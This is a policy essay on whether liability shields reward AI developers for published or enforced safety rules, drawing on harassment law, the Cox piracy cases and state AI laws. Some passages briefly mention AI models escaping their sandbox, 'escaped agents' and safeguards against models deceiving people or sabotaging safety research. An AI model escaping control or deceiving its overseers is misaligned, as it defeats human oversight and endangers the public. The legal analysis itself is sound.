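These changes are relative, so a 5% loss would have taken white women from 26% of management jobs in the average workplace in 2002 to about 25%. Manager training did much better in some workplaces. White women gained about 16% in those that started with the fewest women managers, and black, Hispanic and Asian American women gained 14 to 16% where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs.

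Dobbin and Kalev think manager training worked because it treated trainees as allies who could help a victim, and gave them something to do. Training for all employees treated men as suspects. In laboratory studies, men already inclined to harass sometimes became more accepting of harassment after such training. Grievance procedures exposed women to retaliation. In one survey of federal workers, two-thirds of those who had complained said they suffered retaliation. Companies also rarely moved or fired the harasser.

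The number of women managers is an indirect measure, since women also leave for better jobs and companies hire them for many reasons. A company might also introduce a grievance procedure because harassment was already getting worse, and the procedure would then be wrongly blamed for departures. The researchers did check whether manager training was merely a sign that a company wanted more women in charge. If it was, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, but it did not.

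The legal defence does not reflect these differences. An employer can cite training and a grievance procedure as evidence of reasonable care whether the training teaches managers to intervene or lectures everyone on what is forbidden. An AI developer's long list of prohibited uses resembles the lecture, while a reviewer with the authority to stop a dangerous conversation resembles the trained manager. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that courts should ask who can intervene and whether they do.

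Dobbin and Kalev also recommend ombuds offices, which hear complaints confidentially and let the victim decide whether to take them further. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's office was receiving 500 complaints a year by the early 1980s, which shows that people were willing to use it but not that harassment fell. An employer considering only its legal position might hesitate to open one, because the complaints would be evidence that it has a problem.

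### The provider that reconnected its pirates

Congress itself created the piracy defence in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which offers internet companies safe harbours from liability for customers' copyright infringement. To qualify, a company must adopt and "reasonably implement" a policy for ending the service of repeat infringers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Companies that host users' files must generally also remove infringing ones when the copyright owner complains. Companies can choose not to meet these conditions, but they must then defend themselves under ordinary copyright law.

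Cox Communications, a large American internet provider, had a written policy for ending the accounts of subscribers accused of piracy. It counted the complaints against each subscriber, moved from emailed warnings to temporary suspensions, and would consider ending the service after the thirteenth complaint. BMG, a music company, sued Cox in 2014 and obtained emails showing that for years Cox had ended accounts, then promptly restored them and reset the count to zero. A manager called this an "unwritten semi-policy" and told staff that ending the account fulfilled Cox's obligation, even though the customer could come straight back. In 2012 Cox largely stopped ending accounts for piracy. It also automatically deleted the notices that BMG's agent sent.

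In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and could not use the safe harbour. The court also threw out BMG's $25 million verdict because the trial judge had misdescribed the knowledge BMG had to prove, and the companies settled before a new trial.

Cox's practice of restoring accounts it had disconnected is a clear example of a defensive restriction. Staff made a show of enforcing the policy because they thought this would protect the company legally, and the people they disconnected could soon download music again. The words "reasonably implement" allowed the court to consider what happened to the subscribers, not just the written policy.

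### A billion dollars, then nothing

Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018 over downloads in 2013 and 2014, a period for which Cox had lost the safe harbour. A monitoring company had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers to piracy, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). At trial the music companies showed that Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in those years and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. In 2019 the jury found that Cox had acted wilfully and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 songs and recordings, just under $100,000 each. The legal maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 per work.

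The music companies had relied on two theories, vicarious liability and contributory infringement. Vicarious liability in copyright requires the defendant to profit directly from infringement that it could have stopped. The Fourth Circuit rejected that claim because subscribers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated anything. Contributory infringement had long covered companies that knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Fourth Circuit upheld the contributory infringement finding against Cox, which had kept serving people it had reason to know were repeat infringers, and ordered a new trial on damages alone (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

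On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices in *Cox v. Sony*, noted that the Copyright Act does not say when one person must pay for another's infringement. Judges had developed those rules, and he did not want to extend them beyond the court's precedents. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) quotes the resulting test, under which a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement".

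A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. The file-sharing company Grokster induced infringement by marketing its software to people who had used Napster to swap music. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. In 1984 the court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because people could lawfully use them to watch a broadcast later. Internet access has far more lawful uses than a video recorder, and Cox had not promoted piracy, so its knowledge that a particular subscriber would probably pirate again was not enough to prove intent. Kagan had reasoned similarly about gun makers the year before.

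Cox's weak enforcement even helped it under this test. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the court counted Cox's contract terms, warnings, suspensions and occasional terminations as signs that it had discouraged piracy. In *BMG*, the court had asked instead whether Cox reasonably implemented its policy. A half-enforced policy is poor evidence of that, but it can be good evidence that a company did not want customers to break its rules.

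### Sotomayor's warning

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent. But she thought the majority went too far by limiting liability to inducement and tailored services, because the court's earlier cases had left room for other grounds, such as aiding and abetting. She warned that the ruling upset the bargain Congress made in 1998. Internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", she wrote, and so have little reason to meet the conditions of the safe harbour.

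Sony had also argued that the safe harbour would have no effect if providers had no obligation to cut off repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the statute "merely creates new defenses from liability", as quoted by TechSpot. A company that fails to qualify loses that defence but keeps its others, and under the statute its failure to qualify must not count against it. This reading of the statute is convincing, because Congress offered protection to companies that might otherwise be liable and did not order anyone to disconnect pirates.

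Thomas's reply does not resolve Sotomayor's practical concern. If Cox would win without the safe harbour, it loses revenue by cutting off a paying customer and gains almost no advantage in court. PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels* reports that Cox welcomed the ruling as confirmation that internet providers "are not copyright police". The record industry's trade association replied that the jury had seen overwhelming evidence that Cox knowingly facilitated theft.

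Her prediction may be too pessimistic. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026), Perkins Coie expects most companies to keep following the safe-harbour rules for extra protection. That makes most sense for websites that host files and earn money from the traffic, because they may still face vicarious liability, and less sense for a company like Cox that charges a flat fee. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate whether providers stop complying and, if they do, make some of the conditions mandatory.

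### What would make such a defence work

A defence for having a policy needs a test of whether the company enforces that policy. Otherwise, companies can qualify with paperwork alone. Harassment law already had such a test in the words "reasonable care", but many judges barely applied it. The Fourth Circuit examined Cox's conduct much more closely, perhaps partly because the plaintiff, BMG, could afford to search years of internal records. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer to employers when plaintiffs lacked clout. A statute could reduce this disparity between plaintiffs by making companies produce the records themselves. For example, an AI developer might have to show how many flagged accounts its staff reviewed and how many banned users it caught returning.

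A company can follow its policy even if the policy doesn't work. An employer could investigate every complaint on time, and the women who complained could still quit. Someone Cox permanently disconnected for piracy could sign up with another provider. Results would be a better test, but like Anthropic's totals of banned accounts, they are hard to interpret. Complaints may rise because harassment is spreading or because employees have begun to trust the procedure. A court that demanded good results would also punish careful companies for bad luck.

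The defence also gives no incentive to a company that has no liability to escape. The mere possibility of liability can be enough, though. About 95% of US companies already had harassment grievance procedures when the Supreme Court created the employers' defence in 1998, so fear of lawsuits and worries about reputation had been enough to make companies write them. A clear ruling that nobody can sue removes much of the fear of lawsuits.

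AI developers have not had such a ruling on physical injuries. *Cox* makes it harder to hold them responsible for users' copyright infringement, but as a copyright ruling it does not affect a negligence claim like the passer-by's. If courts decide that developers owe strangers no duty of care, or that Section 230 covers what a model writes, a safe harbour would add little to the protection developers already had. Legislators who wanted working safeguards would then have to require them outright.

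## AI laws that reward or require published limits

A legislature can ask an AI developer to publish its limits, to follow them, or to submit to an outside check. The harassment and piracy defences worked very differently depending on which of these the courts required, and recent AI laws and bills also differ in which they ask for.

Most of these laws reward or require a safety framework, in which a developer describes how it tests its own models for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if it finds them. This differs from a use restriction, which only users can break, because the developer itself can break the framework, for example by skipping a test it promised to run. The two overlap when a framework commits the developer to a safeguard, such as a classifier for dangerous biology, that also enforces a ban in its usage policy.

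### A shield for publishing: Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

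To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol and, when it released the model, a transparency report. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plan. The text was slightly stricter, because it also required the developer to have followed its protocol before the release.

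The bill did not require the developer to follow the protocol afterwards. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm, but a developer that stopped monitoring a month after release would apparently have kept its protection, unless a court considered that reckless. Monitoring users after release is a large part of what makes a use restriction genuine, so the bill rewarded developers more for planning to enforce a restriction than for enforcing it.

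A developer could also skip both documents if it did not foresee its model differing materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. If it had a similar protocol, it could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

The bill would not have affected the passer-by's lawsuit, because an ordinary bomb is not on its list of weapons and the other route does not apply when a human is the bomber. Suppose instead that the man had used the model to make nerve gas. The victims or their families could sue the developer for negligence if he killed or seriously injured 99 people, but not if the total reached 100. Under Hand's formula, the care a company owes increases with the size of the harm, but SB 3444 would have removed the negligence claim for the largest harms.

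OpenAI supported the bill. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified that the country needed federal regulation to avoid inconsistent state rules. A spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither argument is a reason for victims to lose their claims, since Illinois could have copied other states' safety rules without a liability shield.

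A better argument for limiting liability for catastrophes is that no company can pay more than its total assets, so the threat of a larger judgment adds little deterrence. Congress accepted a version of this argument for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what operators owe but requires them to contribute to insurance pools. Those pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. SB 3444 had no such pool. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested making AI companies carry insurance, which would at least encourage insurers to estimate the risks.

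Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, objected that the bill would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

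Weil's objection is persuasive, but the duty to follow the protocol before release makes the requirement a little stronger than he suggested. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The official record, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 and lists no later action.

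### Defences in Utah, Texas and Colorado

In 2025, Utah gave suppliers of mental-health chatbots a defence with stricter conditions. To use it, a supplier must have a written policy that states the chatbot's purpose, abilities and limitations and explains how the supplier tests it and responds when a user is in danger. The supplier must also file the policy with the state and have complied with it at the time of the alleged violation. The defence is part of Utah's licensing law for mental-health professionals, so it may not protect a supplier against a wrongful-death suit.

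The defences in Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act do not require a published document. The act, in force since January 2026, forbids, among other things, developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company is not liable under the act merely because somebody else used its system in a forbidden way, even if the company had no use restriction or did not enforce one.

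A company in Texas also has a defence if it discovers a violation through methods such as adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave. This rewards a company for looking for problems, the opposite of the incentive that worried developers after Tumbler Ridge. But the defences apply only to claims under the act, so they would not defeat a negligence suit by a bombing victim.

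Colorado's 2024 AI law concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised risk-management framework. It also required developers to tell their customers about known harmful or inappropriate uses. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026 before it took effect, and Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that a working group was already considering further amendments. The 2024 text is therefore a useful example of how to design a defence, but companies should not assume that they can still rely on it.

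### California makes developers follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not protect developers from liability. The text in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. This duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations.

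The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and uses outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so California has little say over the military uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought about.

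The law sets few minimum standards for what a framework must promise. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 imposes much lighter requirements on use restrictions. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish the intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use, but it does not have to enforce those restrictions. A developer's ban on home-made guns can therefore remain defensive without violating SB 53, as long as the developer lists the ban and does not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

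If a developer's framework says it will run a classifier to enforce a ban on biological weapons, the developer would break SB 53 by switching the classifier off without changing the framework. The law can thus indirectly turn a voluntary safeguard into a legal duty and help keep a use restriction genuine. But it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave specific safeguards out of the framework.

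Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. For the smallest company the law covers, this is at most

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

of a year's revenue for each violation. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that expects to earn much more by releasing a model early. Bad publicity and a finding that victims could use in their own lawsuits may worry it more.

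### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about SB 53 began in February 2026, after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

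OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

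Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but if a developer can wait until it releases a model to decide what its own unclear rules mean, a legal duty to follow them restrains it very little. Courts could discourage vague drafting by reading unclear commitments against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts, though this might also lead developers to promise less.

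A second complaint was easier to check. OpenAI said in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework, and said the newer framework explained how those practices fitted the regulations.

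That answer is not very satisfying because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. The group cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, but OpenAI did not publish them. Whether that omission breaks the law depends partly on whether the framework promised publication or only an assessment.

In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, it said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on either complaint by early December. California's suit against OpenAI over its escaped agents relies on older laws about business practices and public nuisance.

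SB 53 also did little to help the public learn about that escape. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that meet a narrow definition, which generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI originally opposed the law but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

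### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses much the same approach. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws all require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Paypers, a financial news site, reported in November 2026 that developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also reported that a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

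Because the laws are similar, a developer can write one framework for all three states. The laws also share a gap, since a developer that follows a weak framework may comply with all of them.

### Illinois brings in auditors

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the rest of the law closely tracks California's and New York's.

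The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require that the documents stay on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

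This would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because an auditor could have asked OpenAI's staff what tests they ran and why they thought the extra safeguards unnecessary. Anthropic had supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which dealt more directly with unclear promises. It would also have required the auditor to identify any part of a safety plan too unclear to check. The plan itself would have had to be able to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, so a developer could not have complied by following a weak one.

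SB 3261 would have required child-safety plans and incident reports, with fines for violations. Munis reported that it would make developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress, but the bill's text contains no such rule.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its own document? | Before release, to earn the shield | Yes | Yes |
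| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for large developers | None for breaking the protocol | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Victims' negligence suits | Barred for critical harms | Not addressed | Unaffected |

SB 315 does not let victims sue over violations of the act, but it preserves their rights under other laws. A victim could try to use a critical audit report as evidence that the developer knew its controls were failing. A clean report would be better evidence of the developer's care than the framework alone.

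The auditor checks compliance with the act, which requires a developer to follow its safety framework but only to list its use restrictions. So a developer could pass every audit without enforcing its ban on home-made guns. The auditor would examine a use restriction in depth only if the framework relied on it to reduce a catastrophic risk.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that the Illinois requirement also met resistance during the debate, and that New York requires a single audit once a developer is large enough. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by contrast, finds no equivalent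 requirement in California or New York.

There may not yet be enough qualified auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, argues that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and assess companies' claims. A firm with expertise in accounting but not biology can confirm that a developer ran a test for pathogens, but can't judge whether the test was any good.

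### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. As a reward, certified developers would be protected from tort liability when users misused their models, but not from claims under consumer-protection or civil-rights law.

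Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He wants a governance system to encourage safeguards including monitoring for illicit requests. A certifier could therefore check directly whether a developer enforces its use restrictions, which neither SB 53 nor SB 315 generally requires. He acknowledges that such monitoring is often impossible for developers that publish their models' weights.

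Competition between certifiers could make them lenient, since developers would prefer one that is cheap and easily satisfied. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling risky securities paid for the ratings. Ball's plan includes government oversight and safeguards against this leniency, but their success would depend on whether officials were willing to withdraw a certifier's authorisation before a disaster.

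Certification could also fall behind the technology, because the burden of a safeguard can drop within weeks, as it did for Fable 5's biology classifier. A court deciding a negligence suit can take that change into account, but a certified developer has little legal reason to do more than its certificate requires. Ball could answer that certifiers can update their standards faster than courts decide cases, and they probably can if they want to.

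The unfairness to victims is harder to resolve. If the bomber used a certified model, the passer-by would lose her claim against the developer even if its staff had been careless in her case. Better safeguards might prevent more bombings than the threat of lawsuits does, but that would not pay her hospital bills. A compensation fund paid for by certified developers would reduce this unfairness. The law could also withdraw the protection from a developer that did not follow its certified procedures.

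Finally, certification, like any safe harbour, would attract only developers that feared liability in the first place.

### The EU's Article 25

EU law gives some legal effect to a provider's written statement that a use is excluded. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit. Suppose a company sells an AI system for writing advertisements, and a customer turns it into a tool for choosing whom to hire. Under Article 25, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on duties such as risk management and human oversight.

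The original provider would normally have to give the customer technical information and reasonable help in meeting those duties, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exclusion applies even if the provider doesn't filter or monitor use, so a provider can adopt it purely to avoid work. It may still discourage some customers from making the change, since they would have to meet the high-risk rules without the provider's help.

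Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its advertising and sales materials, so a provider that forbids use in hiring while promoting the system to recruiters would have a weak case that hiring is not an intended purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must include their acceptable use policies in the documentation they keep for regulators and supply to companies building on the model. Like SB 53, this requirement makes providers record their rules about use but does not make them enforce every rule.

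Article 25 allocates duties under the AI Act and does not decide who compensates an injured person. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a February bill, would have used a similar idea in tort law. A business that deployed an AI system would have been liable as if it were the developer when it intentionally misused the system contrary to the express warranty and so caused harm. A developer could use a clear written limit to show such misuse.

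### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is much less favourable to written limits. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts may presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

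Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a child's predictable behaviour. Instructions and warnings count as part of the product's presentation, but the directive's introductory text says they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore could not rely on an age limit in its terms if it knew many children used its chatbot and did little to protect them.

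The directive also bars manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people. A court may reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault, so a use restriction can still matter when the person who broke it sues. But a third party's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. A manufacturer in Tesla's position in *Benavides* would therefore owe the bystanders full compensation instead of a third, and could then try to recover part of that from the driver. The total would probably be smaller than in Florida, because the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

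It is still unclear whether a dangerous answer makes a chatbot defective. The directive's introductory text says information is not a product, and the EU's highest court reached a similar result under the old rules in 2021. In that case, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and an injured reader lost her product-liability claim. A developer would compare its model's answers to the newspaper column. A victim of a chatbot's answer would reply that she is suing over the software that generated it and the safeguards that software lacked. That distinction is reasonable, but no EU court appears to have tested it.

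### Federal proposals

Congress could override much of this state legislation. In March 2026 the White House urged it to do so in a legislative framework, which PPC Land quotes as saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The framework also recommended stopping states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. It has no legal force, and it does not specify whether "penalising" would include an ordinary negligence judgment.

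Members of Congress have proposed opposite approaches to liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis' RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from suits over mistakes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limitations and tell professionals which uses are appropriate. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill is closer to SB 3444 than to SB 315. However, protecting developers in exchange for disclosure makes more sense when the user is a trained doctor who can act on a warning than when the injured person is a stranger hurt by a bomb.

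The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead let injured people sue developers under a federal product-liability law. It would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. A usage policy could still help a developer show that somebody misused its model, but the developer could rely less on its other terms.

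Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and Congress does not appear to have adopted the White House's recommendations. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, SB 53 would no longer require developers to follow their published frameworks, but victims could still sue for negligence. If Congress also blocked suits over users' crimes, the passer-by would have no claim against the developer, which would lose one of its main legal reasons to enforce its weapons ban.

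## Calculating whether silence, a written rule or an enforced rule costs least

A developer deciding how to address the use of its AI for bomb-making has three options. It can say nothing, publish a ban without enforcing it, or publish a ban and enforce it. The cheapest option depends on how courts treat each one. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose that one kind of misuse would do $4 billion of harm, and that without enforcement it has a 2% chance of happening each year. Enforcement costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%. A written rule alone costs $0.2 million a year and prevents nothing. Let q be the chance that the harm, if it happens, ends with the developer paying for all of it. A developer that cares only about money then expects to spend each year

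cost of the rule + (yearly chance of harm × $4 billion × q)

A silent developer with a q of 25% would spend 0.02 × $4 billion × 0.25 = $20 million. The table repeats this calculation for each option under three kinds of law.

| What the courts do | Silence | Written rule only | Enforced rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward any policy | $20m (q = 25%) | $16.2m (q = 20%) | $24m (q = 20%) | Written rule |
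| Punish only broken promises | $20m (q = 25%) | $32.2m (q = 40%) | $23m (q = 15%) | Silence |
| Punish silence too | $32m (q = 40%) | $32.2m (q = 40%) | $23m (q = 15%) | Enforced rule |

In the first row, judges give credit for a policy without asking whether anyone applied it, as many did with employers' harassment procedures. The written rule costs $0.2 million and saves $4 million in expected damages. Enforcement would prevent three-quarters of the disasters, but the developer expects to pay for only one in five, so it would start enforcing only if enforcement cost less than $12.2 million a year.

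The second row resembles a world in which deception suits are the only threat. Publishing a rule and ignoring it is the worst choice there, but the developer can avoid those suits by publishing nothing. Courts could not make enforcement cheaper than silence just by being more lenient toward developers that enforce their rules. Those developers would still spend $20 million on enforcement even if courts never made them pay anything, and silence costs the same amount.

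The third row changes only the treatment of silence. Courts might, for example, hold a developer negligent for lacking a filter whether or not it had published a ban. If q for an enforced rule stays at 15%, enforcement becomes cheaper than silence once q for silence passes 28.75%. If courts ignored both rules and enforcement, so that q was the same for everyone, enforcement would save more than it cost only when q was above one-third.

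For society as a whole, q is irrelevant because somebody bears the harm whether or not the developer pays. Without enforcement, the expected harm is $80 million a year. Enforcement costs $20 million and prevents $60 million of that harm, which reduces the total cost to $40 million and easily passes Hand's test. Shavell (2000) calls such a measure a cost-justified precaution in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*. This calculation leaves out lost privacy and the innocent users whom a filter turns away, but those losses would have to exceed $40 million a year to change the answer.

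Nobody has measured q for an AI developer, and the ranking in the table is sensitive to it.

### Why the developer may not pay

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who never end up in court from those who do but cannot pay, and both lower q.

Victims may never discover that a chatbot helped the bomber, especially if he ran a downloaded model on his own computer. If they do discover it, they still have to prove that the help made a difference. If the chance of discovery is 50%, and the chance of then proving this is also 50%, q is at most 25%.

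Settlements have a similar effect. For a developer that cares only about its average costs, settling every such case for $1 billion is equivalent to a 25% chance of paying $4 billion. Immunity can bring q close to zero, as the shield in Illinois's SB 3444 would have done for the disasters it covered.

The harm may also exceed everything the developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. That person has no more reason to be careful than if the liability were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Shavell pointed out that this distorts both the decision to take on a risky activity and the decision about how much care to take. An electric company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety.

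Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the developer in the example has $1.2 billion and loses every case that the law allows it to lose. Under strict liability it pays for any disaster, however careful it was:

silence: 0.02 × $1.2 billion = $24 million

enforcement: $20 million + (0.005 × $1.2 billion) = $26 million

So the developer stays silent. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so enforcing the rule costs only $20 million and is the better choice. If the developer had less than $1 billion in assets, it would not enforce its rule under either system. This result assumes that courts can recognise reasonable care, which is doubtful for software this new.

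Leading developers could probably pay for a $4 billion disaster. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors and Anthropic $32 billion, though they may not still have all of it. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model might be unable to pay for even one serious injury, and no company could pay for a pandemic.

### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised SB 3444, has proposed making developers pay in advance for disasters too big for any court to compensate. Under his proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, they would pay through punitive damages in smaller cases.

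The following invented example is a simplified version. Careless testing creates a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that does $10 million of harm. It also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The catastrophe adds $100 million a year in expected harm, and the developer could never pay for it. If the small accident happens about once in ten years, a court can make the developer bear that cost by adding

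$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

to the damages each time. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of his article, limits these awards to cases where the cheapest further precautions against the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. A classifier for dangerous biology might qualify, since it could stop both an amateur poisoner and someone trying to start a pandemic. A filter for home-made guns probably would not.

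Weil would also make developers strictly liable for some AI harms, because victims often cannot identify a reasonable step that would have prevented their injury. Current law does not count declining to build the system as such a step. Strict liability makes the problem of limited assets worse, as the example of the $1.2 billion developer showed. Weil would therefore require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover a model before training or releasing it.

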